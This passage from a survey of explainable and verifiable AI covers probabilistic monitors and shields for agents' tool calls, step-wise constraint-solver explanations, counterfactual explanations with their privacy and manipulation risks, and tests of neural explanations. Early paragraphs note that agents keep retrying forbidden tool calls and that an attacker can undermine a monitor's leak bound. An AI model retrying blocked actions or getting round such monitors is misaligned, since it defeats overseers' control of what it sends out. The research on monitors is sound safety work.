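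Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, show why rounding probabilities is risky in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026). Suppose an agent is about to send an outside service some text based on two messages, which contain confidential information with probabilities 0.45 and 0.25. Both are below one half, so a monitor that rounds lets the text through. But if the two are independent, the chance that at least one is confidential is 0.59.

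They also object to ProbLog's assumption that facts are independent. In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from a file, merges the result with a second file and sends it out. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the removal fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is sensitive with probability 0.2. If these events are independent, the risk of a leak is 27.2 per cent. If the removal fails only on sensitive files, and never when the second file is also sensitive, the risk is 30 per cent. Their monitor computes an upper limit on the risk that holds however the three events depend on one another, and blocks the action if that limit is too high. The limit is reliable only if the three starting probabilities are accurate and an attacker can't make the removal tool fail more often.

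In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) found that when a shield only blocks forbidden tool calls, language-model agents may keep attempting them and never finish the task. Their shield also suggests a permitted next step when it blocks a call. Where the agent's word probabilities are accessible, it can suppress the words of forbidden calls and raise those of useful ones, much as the Leuven shield reweights actions, although MENTOR's rules contain no probabilities. Language models turn a company's manual into formal rules about the order and content of tool calls, then check the rules against test cases. Anand and colleagues say that agreement on these cases is some evidence that the rules match the manual, but does not prove that they capture every requirement.

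## Explanations derived from a solver: step-by-step constraint reasoning

A constraint solver has to find values that satisfy a whole list of rules at once, for instance in a staff roster, whereas a shield applies written rules to one action at a time. A planner who gets a strange roster, or is told that none exists, will want to know why. Bogaerts, Guns and their colleagues derive explanations from the constraints themselves. Their systems contain no neural network, so they show how well a purely symbolic system can explain its answers.

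### Three diners and three sauces

Angie, Damon and Elisa each order a different pasta sauce: arrabiata, pesto or puttanesca. There are three clues:

1. Angie or Elisa chose arrabiata.
2. Angie did not choose arrabiata.
3. Damon did not choose pesto.

Two general rules apply to every puzzle of this kind. Each person has exactly one sauce, and each sauce goes to exactly one person. The only solution is that Elisa has arrabiata, Damon has puttanesca and Angie has pesto.

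A solver alternates between propagation, which removes values that a constraint rules out, and search, which guesses a value and backs up if the guess fails. It might guess that Damon chose arrabiata, find that this violates clue 1, record the failure and guess again. It also rewrites the clues into simpler formulas with helper variables that mean nothing to the user. Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences*, say that a log of these steps would quickly overwhelm a user. Most of the guesses in the log don't lead to the solution, and a failed guess about Damon doesn't explain why Angie has pesto.

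### Small steps with a price

Bogaerts, Gamba, Jens Claes and Guns replaced the log with a sequence of small deductions in *Step-wise Explanations of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2020). The longer account is by Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020), in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*, which a journal published in 2021. Each step takes some known facts $E$ and some constraints $S$ and derives new facts $N$, so that

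$$E \wedge S \models N$$

No fact or constraint in a step may be superfluous. Many steps meet this condition, so the program also needs a measure of difficulty. For logic grid puzzles, the researchers chose

$$\text{cost} = \text{base} + |E| + 5\,|S|$$

where $|E|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of facts and constraints used. The base is 100 for each clue. A step without clues has a base of 0 if it uses one general rule and 100 if it combines several. The program always takes the cheapest step available. For the three diners, this gives the following sequence:

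| Step | Known facts used | Constraint used | New facts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | clue 2 | Angie: not arrabiata | 105 |
| 2 | none | clue 3 | Damon: not pesto | 105 |
| 3 | Angie: not arrabiata | clue 1 | Elisa: arrabiata | 106 |
| 4 | Elisa: arrabiata | one sauce per person | Elisa: not pesto, not puttanesca | 6 |
| 5 | Elisa: arrabiata | one person per sauce | Damon: not arrabiata | 6 |
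| 6 | Damon: not arrabiata, not pesto | one sauce per person | Damon: puttanesca | 7 |
| 7 | Damon: puttanesca | one person per sauce | Angie: not puttanesca | 6 |
| 8 | Angie: not arrabiata, not puttanesca | one sauce per person | Angie: pesto | 7 |

In step 6, Damon must have one of three sauces and earlier steps have excluded two, so he has the third. The program could have derived this at the start by combining clues 1 and 3 with both general rules. That single step would have had a cost of 220, and a reader would have had to keep four constraints in mind at once.

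The weights reflect the researchers' own observations, for instance that people find a known fact easier to use than a clue. They tested the method on nine puzzles from a book and a harder one about pasta, sent by someone who had got stuck on it. The explanations took 83 to 122 steps. Most steps used a single general rule, and none needed two clues at once. The program minimises the cost of each step, not of the whole sequence, and the costs are only a guess at what people find easy. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) examines which steps people prefer.

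### Explaining a hard step by contradiction

Even the step the program scores as easiest can be hard to follow. In the pasta puzzle, one clue says that the person who ordered rotini paid either $8 more or $8 less than Damon. The program combined this clue with three known facts (Damon did not eat farfalle, and neither capellini nor tagliolini costs $16) and concluded that farfalle does not cost $8.

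The program therefore explains such a step with a smaller, nested sequence of steps that starts by assuming the opposite of the step's conclusion. Suppose farfalle does cost $8. Damon did not eat it, so he did not pay $8. Farfalle then doesn't cost $16, and neither do capellini and tagliolini, so rotini must. By the clue, Damon paid $8 or $24. The puzzle has no price of $24, and he did not pay $8, so the assumption is wrong.

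Every inner step must be rated easier than the step it explains. The program found such an explanation for every step that combined a clue with general rules, and these explanations had two to four inner steps on average. Bogaerts and colleagues admit that people would reason a little differently. The program sometimes derives a fact it never uses, or lists several things that are false where one true fact would do.

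### Finding the cheapest step

To explain a fact $n$, the program takes the known facts $I$ and all the constraints $T$ and adds the claim that $n$ is false:

$$I \wedge T \wedge \neg n$$

This set is contradictory because $n$ follows from the rest. The program then looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which is a contradictory subset that becomes consistent if any element is removed. Removing $\neg n$ from this subset leaves an explanation of $n$ with nothing superfluous.

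A minimal explanation can still have a high score, however. By step 6, the set for "Damon chose puttanesca" contains both the seven-point explanation and the 220-point one. Both are minimal, so an ordinary algorithm may return either. The 2020 program worked around this by trying small groups of constraints first, and it took between 15 minutes and a few hours per puzzle.

*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) presents a better algorithm for explaining constraint satisfaction problems (CSPs). It looks for an optimal constrained unsatisfiable subset, which is the contradictory subset with the lowest total weight among those that meet a given condition. Here, the subset must contain the denial of exactly one fact still to be explained. A single search can therefore cover all the unexplained facts, whereas the older method ran a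 separate search for each.

The algorithm alternates between two solvers. One proposes the cheapest set that meets a growing list of demands, and the other checks whether the proposed set is contradictory. Suppose it is explaining why Elisa chose arrabiata, after steps 1 and 2:

- The first proposal contains only the denial, "Elisa did not choose arrabiata". This is not contradictory, since Damon could have arrabiata, Angie pesto and Elisa puttanesca. That assignment breaks only clue 1, so every contradictory set must contain clue 1.
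- The next proposal is the denial and clue 1. Now Angie could have arrabiata, Elisa pesto and Damon puttanesca. This breaks clue 2 and the known fact that Angie did not choose arrabiata, so the set must contain one of the two. The fact is much cheaper.
- The denial, clue 1 and the fact about Angie contradict one another. This is step 3 in the table.

The result is certain to be the lowest-cost contradictory set. For each assignment, a contradictory set must contain at least one constraint that the assignment breaks, since otherwise the assignment would satisfy the whole set. Every contradictory set therefore meets all the demands, and the algorithm has found the lowest-cost set that does.

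Gamba and colleagues timed the explanations for the ten logic grid puzzles. A complete explanation took 23 to 137 seconds for the puzzles from the book and 286 seconds for the pasta puzzle. The first step appeared within four seconds, and each later step took about half a second or less, except in the pasta puzzle, where it took three seconds, so the method is fast enough to give hints to someone who is stuck.

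On a larger collection of 403 puzzles, including Sudokus, the best version explained 311 within an hour each, as many as a plain method without the cost guarantee. The plain method often missed very low-cost steps, but the researchers note that the comparison favors their algorithm because they left out the extra searches that earlier programs used to improve their explanations.

### When there is no solution

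Planners often need an explanation because the solver has found that no solution exists. The usual help is a minimal unsatisfiable subset of the constraints, which shows where the conflict is but not how it arises. Bleukx and colleagues' 2023 paper uses this example, in which $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers from 1 to 3 and the other variables are whole numbers from 0 to 3:

$$x + y + z \ge 7, \qquad x + y + w \le 4, \qquad x \le v, \qquad v + z \le 3$$

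The first, third and fourth constraints already conflict. The third and fourth give $x + z \le 3$, and $y$ is at most 3, so $x + y + z$ can't exceed 6, which violates the first. A reader has to combine all three constraints to see the conflict.

A sequence from the paper uses at most two constraints per step. The first two constraints force $z$ to be 3, the third makes $v$ at least 1, and the fourth then fails. Using a single constraint per step lengthens the sequence to seven steps, in which the same three constraints narrow the ranges in turn until no values are left. The best explanation is therefore a compromise between the number of steps and the size of each.

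Explaining why a problem has no solution also requires more selection than explaining a puzzle, where every derived fact is part of the solution, because most facts a program could derive are irrelevant to the conflict. Bleukx and colleagues build a sequence of steps greedily, then remove steps that no later step depends on and simplify the rest.

### From machine-checkable proofs to explanations

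Solvers sometimes give wrong answers, so some now output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. This practice, called proof logging, is well established for SAT solvers and is spreading to constraint solvers.

A solver proof is already a chain of small justified steps, but it is hard for people to follow. A step can derive a long statement such as "$x$ is not 3, or $y$ is not 2, or helper variable 17 is 0", and its reasons are the solver's rewritten constraints. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) convert such proofs into explanations. Their program removes every step that derives something about a helper variable and passes its reasons on to the later steps that relied on it. It replaces the rewritten constraints with the user's originals and deletes steps that the conclusion doesn't need. Then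 it removes steps about several variables, so that each remaining step only narrows the range of one variable. It can also search for a smaller set of reasons for each step.

The researchers compared this with their 2023 method on 100 unsolvable Sudokus, 100 scheduling problems and 102 small models in which they had planted an error, such as a number off by one. The table covers only the problems that all the methods finished. It gives the average number of steps and, in brackets, the average number of constraints in the hardest step.

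| Method | Sudoku | Scheduling | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 method | 37.2 (1.2) | 2.1 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.4) |
| Converted proof | 85.9 (7.5) | 24.3 (2.7) | 11.5 (3.5) |
| Converted proof, smaller reasons | 62.6 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.0) | 8.6 (2.0) |

Plain conversion was about 100 times faster than the 2023 method on the Sudokus and scheduling problems, and the slowest variant was at least ten times faster. The 2023 method ran out of time or memory on 29 of the models with planted errors. Bleukx and colleagues say their best variant produces explanations of similar quality to the 2023 method's. This is true for scheduling, but its Sudoku explanations were much longer on average.

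The scheduling results are the closest this work comes to industry. In a job-shop problem, each job is a series of tasks on different machines, and a machine can handle one task at a time. The researchers set a deadline that no schedule could meet. At least half of the best explanations consisted of one step with one constraint, which suggests that the deadline often left too little time for a single machine or job. A factory planner could find such a conflict by adding up hours, so these benchmarks don't show whether the method can explain conflicts that planners find hard.

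Problems that force the solver to make many guesses are harder to explain. In *Towards Step-Wise Explanations of Large Search Trees*, Bleukx, Stuckey and Guns (2026) build explanations for these problems from solver proofs and break complex steps into nested ones. The explanations are often concise and use the user's own constraints, ideally one per step. The nesting sometimes becomes deep, and the method works only with solvers that produce proofs.

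### Faithful to the stated model

These explanations are faithful by construction, because each step is an implication that a program can check. The steps may differ from the route the solver took, but they are still valid because they show that the answer follows from the constraints, which alone determine which answers are correct. A neural network's output follows from its weights, not from a written statement of the task, so an explanation has to describe the computation itself, and a simplified description can be wrong.

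The guarantee covers only facts that hold in every solution. If ten rosters satisfy all the constraints, the constraints don't explain why the solver returned one rather than another. To explain why a schedule is optimal, however, one can add a constraint that the work finish an hour earlier, which makes the problem impossible, and then explain the conflict.

The explanations also do not show whether the constraints describe the real problem. If someone mistakenly enters clue 3 as "Damon did not choose puttanesca", the program proves in equally clear steps that Damon has pesto and Angie has puttanesca. Bogaerts and colleagues note that some knowledge in scheduling and rostering is hard to formalise, especially when it concerns personal matters. Still, readable steps can help a reader who knows the real situation find a wrong constraint, which is what the tests with planted errors examine.

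Translating ordinary language into constraints is a common source of such errors. The 2020 system, ZebraTutor, did this with older language tools and a grammar based on ten puzzles. A user had to correct and approve the list of words and their roles, because puzzle writers use ambiguous words and rely on unstated knowledge. Language models need less preparation, but some of the formulas they wrote for Bortolotti and colleagues were valid in form but wrong. Every step a program derives from such a formula will also be valid in form.

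Language models can also put the steps into words. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a planning method that tries out many possible futures and keeps statistics on them. A language model writes explanations from the recorded search, so people don't have to write explanation logic by hand and update it whenever the problem changes. However, the explanations may not match the record. If a language model worded a solver's steps, the steps would still be provably correct, but someone would have to check the text against them.

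ZebraTutor shows the original clue next to a grid of the facts. With the mistyped clue 3, a reader would see "Damon did not choose pesto" beside a grid with puttanesca crossed out. If a language model worded the step from the formal constraint instead, it would write "Damon did not choose puttanesca", and the mistake would be much harder to notice.

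## Experiments on classifiers: counterfactual explanations at Antwerp

David Martens's group in Antwerp explains a trained classifier's decisions by changing the input until the decision changes, because the classifier contains no written constraints that could explain them.

### Removing words from a document

Martens published the method in 2014 with Foster Provost of New York University, for programs that classify documents, and they tested it on two collections of texts. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (2019) describes their explanation as a minimal set of words whose removal would change the document's class.

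Suppose a company's classifier separates complaints from other messages. It is linear, so it adds up one weight per word, subtracts a threshold of 0.5 and reports a complaint if the resulting score is positive. One message contains "refund" (weight 0.8), "broken" (0.7), "waited" (0.4) and "thanks" (−0.5), and its other words have weight 0. Its score is 0.9.

The search program, SEDC, first removes each word on its own. If no single removal changes the class, it continues from the one that lowered the score most and tries removing a second word.

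| Words removed | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | complaint |
| refund | 0.1 | complaint |
| broken | 0.2 | complaint |
| waited | 0.5 | complaint |
| thanks | 1.4 | complaint |
| refund, broken | −0.6 | other |
| refund, waited | −0.3 | other |
| broken, waited | −0.2 | other |

The program reaches "refund" and "broken" first. For a linear model, this search always finds a smallest possible set, because no other set of the same size lowers the score further. This is not guaranteed for other models. If a model classifies a message as a complaint whenever it contains "refund" or "reimburse", and a message contains both, removing either word alone doesn't change the score, so the search has no drop to guide it.

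The last three rows of the table are all valid explanations of the same decision. Each has two words, neither of them superfluous, and no word occurs in all three.

### The closest case with another outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, came to a similar idea from European data protection law. Their ideal counterfactual alters the values as little as possible and so describes the closest possible world in which the model gives a different answer. For numerical data, this amounts to finding the input $x'$ that minimises

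$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's output, $y'$ the desired output, $d$ the distance from the original input $x$, and $\lambda$ the importance of reaching the desired output. A program can follow the gradient as in training, except that it adjusts the input and leaves the weights alone. This suits neural networks. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2021), in *NICE*, object that the best models for tabular data are often tree ensembles, whose output moves in jumps and has no useful slope.

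As Wachter and co-authors define it, a counterfactual explanation describes what the system "believes", which need not match reality, and making one requires no knowledge of causes. The ensemble would have accepted the refused loan applicant if the debt payments had been 590 euros, but this only describes the model's output on two inputs. Two models with entirely different internals could share it, and it doesn't cover neighbouring inputs. In the two-tree verification example, raising the applicant's income from 2,300 to 2,400 euros lowered the score.

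The counterfactual also doesn't show that lower payments make people more likely to repay. Following it may not even change the model's decision, since an applicant who clears a debt may use up savings that the model also takes into account.

### What makes one counterfactual better than another

Researchers usually judge counterfactuals by four criteria. A sparse one changes few attributes, and a close one changes them by small amounts. A plausible one resembles cases that really occur, so it would not set an applicant's age to 140. An actionable one changes only what the person can change, which excludes attributes such as sex.

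These criteria pull against each other. Closeness needs a common scale, so Brughmans and colleagues divide each numerical change by the attribute's range in the data and count any change of category as 1. Suppose incomes span 4,000 euros and debt payments span 2,000, and the ensemble would accept either of these changes:

| Change | Attributes changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Payments down by 60 | 1 | 60/2,000 = 0.030 |
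| Income up by 80, payments down by 10 | 2 | 80/4,000 + 10/2,000 = 0.025 |

The first is sparser and the second is closer. Neither is wrong, so an algorithm's designer has to decide which counts for more.

### NICE: starting from a real case

The Antwerp group's own algorithm, NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), searches the training data instead of the whole space of possible inputs. It finds the most similar case that the model correctly puts in the other class, then copies that case's values into the applicant's record, one attribute at a time, until the decision changes.

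Suppose the nearest accepted applicant earns 2,700 euros, pays 500 a month on debts and has been in the same job for six years. The refused applicant earns 2,300 euros, pays 650 a month on debts and has been in the same job for two years. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means refusal.

| Values copied from the neighbour | Score |
|---|---|
| none | −0.60 |
| income | −0.20 |
| debt payments | −0.25 |
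| years in job | −0.50 |
| income, debt payments | +0.10 |
| income, years in job | −0.10 |

In the first round, copying the income helps most, so NICE keeps that change, and in the second round, adding the debt payments changes the decision. The search can't fail, because copying every differing value produces the neighbour, whom the model accepts. For ten differing attributes, NICE tries at most 55 of the 1,023 possible mixtures of the two records.

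This version is designed to make few changes. A second version divides each gain in score by the distance travelled. The income's gain of 0.40 over a distance of 0.10 gives 4.0, while the debt payments' gain of 0.35 over 0.075 gives about 4.7, so this version copies the debt payments first. If it copies the income next, both versions produce the same explanation. Brughmans and colleagues found that the two versions often agree. A third version is designed to give plausible explanations. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress and rebuild records from the data, and treats records that the network rebuilds badly as unusual. The fourth returns the neighbour itself.

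Copying whole values has a price. NICE reports an income of 2,700 euros even if 2,450 would have been enough.

In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that a 52-year-old woman in a census dataset earns less than 50,000 dollars a year.

| Version | Capital gains ($) | Age | Hours worked per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her record | 0 | 52 | 60 |
| Few changes, or short distance | 5,178 | 52 | 60 |
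| Plausible | 5,178 | 54 | 60 |
| Whole neighbour | 5,178 | 54 | 50 |

The capital gains alone change the prediction. The plausible version also adds two years to her age, probably because people with such gains tend to be older, so sparsity and plausibility conflict here too. None of the three is very useful as advice, and the last includes working ten fewer hours a week to earn more.

### Coverage and speed on 40 datasets

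Brughmans and colleagues designed NICE for organisations that need a quick explanation for every decision. They give the example of Belgian customs, which handles about 9.5 declarations a second. In their experiment, they trained a neural network and a random forest on each of 40 public datasets with two classes. They then used ten algorithms to explain 200 decisions by each model, for a total of 160,000 attempts. The table shows the share of decisions that each algorithm could explain and its average time.

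| Algorithm | Explained, neural network (%) | Explained, random forest (%) | Seconds, neural network | Seconds, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, few changes | 100 | 100 | 0.015 | 0.57 |
| NICE, plausible | 100 | 100 | 0.081 | 2.1 |
| NICE, whole neighbour | 100 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| What-if Tool | 100 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| SEDC | 78.4 | 72.0 | 0.046 | 1.5 |
| CFproto | 76.7 | 68.2 | 19 | 799 |
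| DiCE | 70.1 | 63.3 | 131 | 2,017 |
| Case-based reasoning | 62.7 | 48.3 | 0.026 | 0.32 |
| GeCo | 49.4 | 39.4 | 1.6 | 6.5 |

The perfect scores follow from the design, and the What-if Tool shares them because it also returns a real neighbour. SEDC has a partial guarantee. On tables it replaces values with the average or most common one, so it can always explain decisions in one direction, towards the class the model assigns to the average case. That may be enough for a lender that only has to explain refusals. The slow times for DiCE and CFproto are a somewhat unfair measure, because the researchers ran their gradient-free versions to give every algorithm the same access to the model.

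NICE also ranked best on sparsity. Its sparse version had an average rank of 1.4 among the ten algorithms for the neural network and 1.3 for the random forest, against 3.2 and 3.3 for SEDC, the best of the others. But an algorithm that found no explanation got the worst rank for that case, so the sparsity ranking partly measures coverage again.

The most useful result for an applicant is that sparse explanations, though easier to read, are more likely to stop working if the bank replaces its model before the applicant acts on them. Of the sparse explanations that NICE produced for the neural network, only 68 per cent also changed the random forest's decision, compared with 94 per cent of whole neighbours.

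All these measures are computed from data. Brughmans and colleagues note that few studies examine which counterfactuals people prefer, and the group has since surveyed people about explanations written as narratives.

### Many correct explanations for one decision

The complaint message had three equally short explanations, and using different algorithms can produce even more. The group's *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) measured how much explanations differ between algorithms, using the same 40 datasets and two kinds of model. It compared the ten counterfactual algorithms with two other well-known methods: Anchors, which gives an if-then rule that holds around a case, and SHAP, which assigns each attribute a share of the score. This produced 192,000 explanations.

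One case was a 26-year-old Native American or Alaskan woman, again with a predicted income below 50,000 dollars. Nine of the ten counterfactual algorithms found an explanation. Two of them changed her sex, four changed her race, and three changed neither. The sparse version of NICE changed only her capital gains, to 8,614 dollars. A lender whose model relied on race could give her that explanation, which would be true but would hide the model's use of race. The six explanations that changed sex or race don't prove that the model used either, because each changed between five and ten of the 14 attributes and some of those changes may have been unnecessary.

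Brughmans and colleagues measured how much a dishonest provider could control which attributes an explanation mentions. For each decision, they computed the percentage of attributes missing from at least one explanation, which the provider could leave out, and the percentage appearing in at least one, which the provider could include. With all ten counterfactual algorithms available, the averages were 99.6 per cent for leaving out and about 62 per cent (random forest) or 63 per cent (neural network) for including.

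The 99.6 per cent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a single explanation that changes 15 per cent of the attributes already leaves out the other 85 per cent, and many of those never mattered to the decision. A regulator would want to know how often a provider could hide an attribute that the model depended on, which the study doesn't measure. The 62 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, since it means that a provider can present most attributes as the reason.

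The type of model made almost no difference, but the algorithms' aims did. Algorithms designed for plausibility change more attributes, and together they covered 57 to 59 per cent of the attributes, compared with 36 to 37 per cent for those designed only to make small changes.

In earlier work, Sofie Goethals, Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou listed six points at which a provider can influence an explanation: the training data, the model, the test data, the choice of algorithm, the algorithm's settings and, for algorithms with a random element, the choice of run.

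Disagreement between explanations can also help, because an applicant who can't earn more may be able to borrow less. Wachter's paper already recommended offering several counterfactuals. Disagreement becomes a problem when the provider and the applicant have opposed interests and one of them picks the explanation. Brughmans and colleagues don't expect any one algorithm to be declared correct, because researchers disagree about which property matters most, so they call for transparency about how the provider arrived at the explanation. That remedy depends on the provider's honesty. A stronger one is for an auditor with access to the model to search directly for cases in which changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision. For tree ensembles, a verifier such as Veritas can also bound the largest effect that such a change could have on any applicant.

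### Looking for discrimination

Goethals (2024), in *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*, describes one such method, PreCoF, which she developed with Martens and Toon Calders. It combines the counterfactual explanations for many decisions to find out whether a model treats a group worse.

The simpler case is explicit bias, where the model uses the sensitive attribute itself. Suppose a bank's model has refused 200 women and 200 men. If changing only the recorded sex turns 30 of the women's refusals into approvals but two of the men's, the model uses sex in a way that disadvantages women.

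Deleting the column for sex doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because other attributes can stand in for sex. PreCoF then compares the attributes that appear in each group's explanations. If part-time work appears in the explanations for 40 per cent of the refused women and 10 per cent of the refused men, it is a possible source of implicit bias. The counterfactuals show the bank which attributes to examine, but a person has to judge whether part-time work is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

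### Explanations that expose other people

Counterfactual explanations can disclose private data. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2022) show this in *The privacy issue of counterfactual explanations*, which describes an "explanation linkage attack" on methods that return real cases, as one version of NICE does. A year earlier, the same group had claimed in the introduction to the NICE paper that counterfactuals let a company explain decisions without disclosing private data.

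Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have accepted a 54-year-old woman in a certain postcode with an income of 3,100 euros, and this woman is a real customer. Anyone who knows a woman of that age in that postcode can guess who she is and learn her income. The mixed records of the other NICE versions reveal less, but they still contain values copied from a real customer.

The proposed remedy uses k-anonymity, a data protection rule that every published description must fit at least $k$ people. With $k = 10$, the bank might replace the age and postcode with "50 to 59" and a whole district, so that at least ten customers match. The explanation then covers many possible applicants, and the model may refuse some of them. Goethals and colleagues therefore introduce pureness, a measure of how far the blurred explanation is still valid. If the model would accept 18 of 20 combinations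 within the stated ranges, for instance, the pureness is 90 per cent. They found that blurring only the explanations preserves their quality better than anonymising the entire dataset first. However, the applicant loses the guarantee, normally given by a counterfactual, that the described change would have worked.

*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks*, by Babaei, Wang and Lautraite (2026) in Montreal, describes another attack, which needs no identifiable neighbour. It treats counterfactuals as a kind of synthetic data and applies attacks developed for such data. The researchers could infer whether a person's record was in the training set from a collection of counterfactuals alone, without access to the model. Membership is itself sensitive if the model was trained on patients with one disease. K-anonymity was designed to prevent records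 from being linked to people, so it can't be assumed to stop this attack.

### Changing the prompt of a language model

A language model produces text that varies from run to run, rather than a decision such as accept or refuse, so "the change that alters the decision" has no obvious meaning. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) expands a short 2025 workshop paper into a method for this case.

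They add a second program that classifies the output, for example as toxic or not, and treat the language model and the classifier as one system. The parts of the prompt that can change may be words, sentences or whole documents, depending on the application. The method mainly replaces a part with underscores instead of deleting it, so that the prompt still shows that something stood there. Because the same prompt can give different outputs, the question is how a change affects the probability of a toxic text.

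Suppose a 50-word prompt about a "greedy landlord" yields a hostile text in 14 of 20 runs, but in 6 of 20 once underscores replace "greedy". Then "greedy" is a prompt-counterfactual explanation of the hostility. Chance can easily produce a false explanation. If the true probability of a hostile text is 70 per cent and masking a certain word has no effect, fewer than half of 20 runs will still turn out hostile 1.7 per cent of the time. Across 50 such words, at least one will pass this test by luck about 58 per cent of the time. Generating fresh outputs from the masked prompt that passed guards against this, but adds to the 1,000 texts that the first round requires.

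The classifier can also mislead. Goethals and colleagues assume it is good enough, but an explanation of the combined system can't distinguish a word that made the text hostile from one that made the classifier misjudge the text. They demonstrate the method on political leaning, toxicity and sentiment, and suggest that developers could use it to find the parts of a prompt that cause unwanted output.

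Asking the model to explain itself would take much less computation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports a test in which language models made predictions from small tables of data and then proposed counterfactuals to their own predictions. OpenAI's o3 always proposed a change that altered its prediction, but the changes were far too large. They overshot by an average of 16 per cent of the data's span for income, 42 per cent for house prices and 50 per cent for heart disease. Across all the models, 2.9 per cent of the proposals were the smallest possible change. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, no model found it more than 32 per cent of the time.

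## Experiments on neural language models: testing explanations at Ghent and Antwerp

An explanation of how a neural network reached its output is harder to check than a counterfactual. A list of the words that supposedly influenced the output can look sensible and still be false, since readers tend to judge it by the words they would have relied on themselves. Researchers at Ghent and Antwerp therefore tested such explanations against something they knew independently, such as the grammar of a language or a clue they had planted in the data. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2023 and concerns networks far smaller than today's language models.

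### Word endings in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish

The Spanish adjective *económicas* is feminine because of its *a* and plural because of its *s*. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction* (2018), Godin, Demuynck, Demeester and colleagues at IDLab in Ghent asked whether neural networks learn such rules on their own. They trained two kinds of network to read single words letter by letter and predict grammatical features such as gender, number and tense. One was a convolutional network, which looks at short runs of letters, and the other was an LSTM, which reads the word from both ends and keeps a running memory.

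They explained the predictions with contextual decomposition, a method that Murdoch and colleagues had developed for LSTMs and that the Ghent team extended to convolutional networks. The user picks some letters, and the method splits every number in the network into a part that comes from those letters and a part that comes from everything else:

$$z = \beta + \gamma$$

Sums are easy to split, but the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, is not. Suppose the chosen letters contribute 3 to a neuron and the rest contribute −2, so its input and output are both 1. If we add the chosen letters first, they raise the output from 0 to 3, and the rest then lower it to 1. If we add the rest first, the output stays at 0, and the chosen letters then raise it to 1. The method averages the two orders, which gives the chosen letters 2 and the rest −1. The parts always add up to the network's real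 score, but the split is an approximation.

Godin and colleagues tested the method by adding an artificial character in front of Spanish words, with probability $p$ if the word was singular and $1-p$ if it was plural. At $p = 1$ the character shows whether the word is singular or plural, and the method always ranked it as the most important one. At $p = 0.5$ it carries no information, and the method attributed the prediction to other letters.

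The researchers then compared the method's choices with 755 cases in which linguists had marked the letters that express a feature. In almost all settings, the highest-scoring letters were the marked ones at least half the time. When they considered only groups of neighbouring letters and accepted either of the two highest-scoring groups, agreement was 76 to 93 per cent across the three languages. For a one-letter ending in a ten-letter word, two random guesses would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

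The mismatches are harder to interpret. In the Finnish *olivat* ("were"), the *i* marks the past tense. The decomposition gave the most credit to the *i* in the convolutional network, but to the *v* in the LSTM. The *v* belongs to another ending, yet the LSTM's answer was right. Either the LSTM used the *v* or the decomposition credited the wrong letter. A grammar can't show which, because it describes the language and not the network. The planted character is a better test of the method, though it is a much simpler clue than most real ones.

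### Rules that imitate a classifier

Scores for single letters or words don't show how clues combine. At Antwerp, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018), in *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, tried to imitate a whole network with if-then rules. The network sorted newsgroup messages into four subjects. For each message, they multiplied each word's value by its gradient for the class the network chose, and kept only the sign. A word gets 1 if it makes that class more probable, −1 if less probable, and normally 0 if it is absent. A rule learner then looked for combinations that predict the network's answer. One rule was that a message is about electronics if "circuit" gets 1, which held for all 32 messages the rule covered.

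In the table, precision is the share of the rules' decisions for a subject that match the network's. Recall is the share of the network's decisions for that subject that the rules reproduce.

| Subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Medicine | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Electronics | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cryptography | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The rules are usually right when they apply, but they miss 39 per cent of the messages that the network assigned to cryptography. Their overall F1 score was 0.80. This figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers learned and scored the rules on the same messages and kept the best result from many runs. Other rule sets that scored within one point of the best shared only 50 to 79 per cent of their rules with it, although they classified 94 to 97 per cent of the messages the same way. Each set is therefore one of several possible descriptions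 of the network.

Two years later the same team applied the idea to LSTMs in *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans, 2020). They used short phrases instead of single words, learned the rules from training documents only and scored them on new ones. They also built documents from sentences in hospital records and labelled them by a known rule. A document is labelled as a case of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, if it mentions an infection and at least two signs of inflammation and doesn't negate them. The table gives the F1 score for agreement with the network, in per cent, with the number of rules in brackets.

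| Texts | Rules that use the network's gradients | Rules from the phrases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed sepsis documents, four networks | 98.2 to 99.97 (2 to 49) | 75.7 to 84.3 (26 to 63) |
| Hospital notes, including discharge notes | 97.9 (16) | 61.7 (825) |
| Hospital notes, without discharge notes | 77.3 (196) | did not finish |
| Sentences labelled for sentiment | 80.2 (87) | did not finish |

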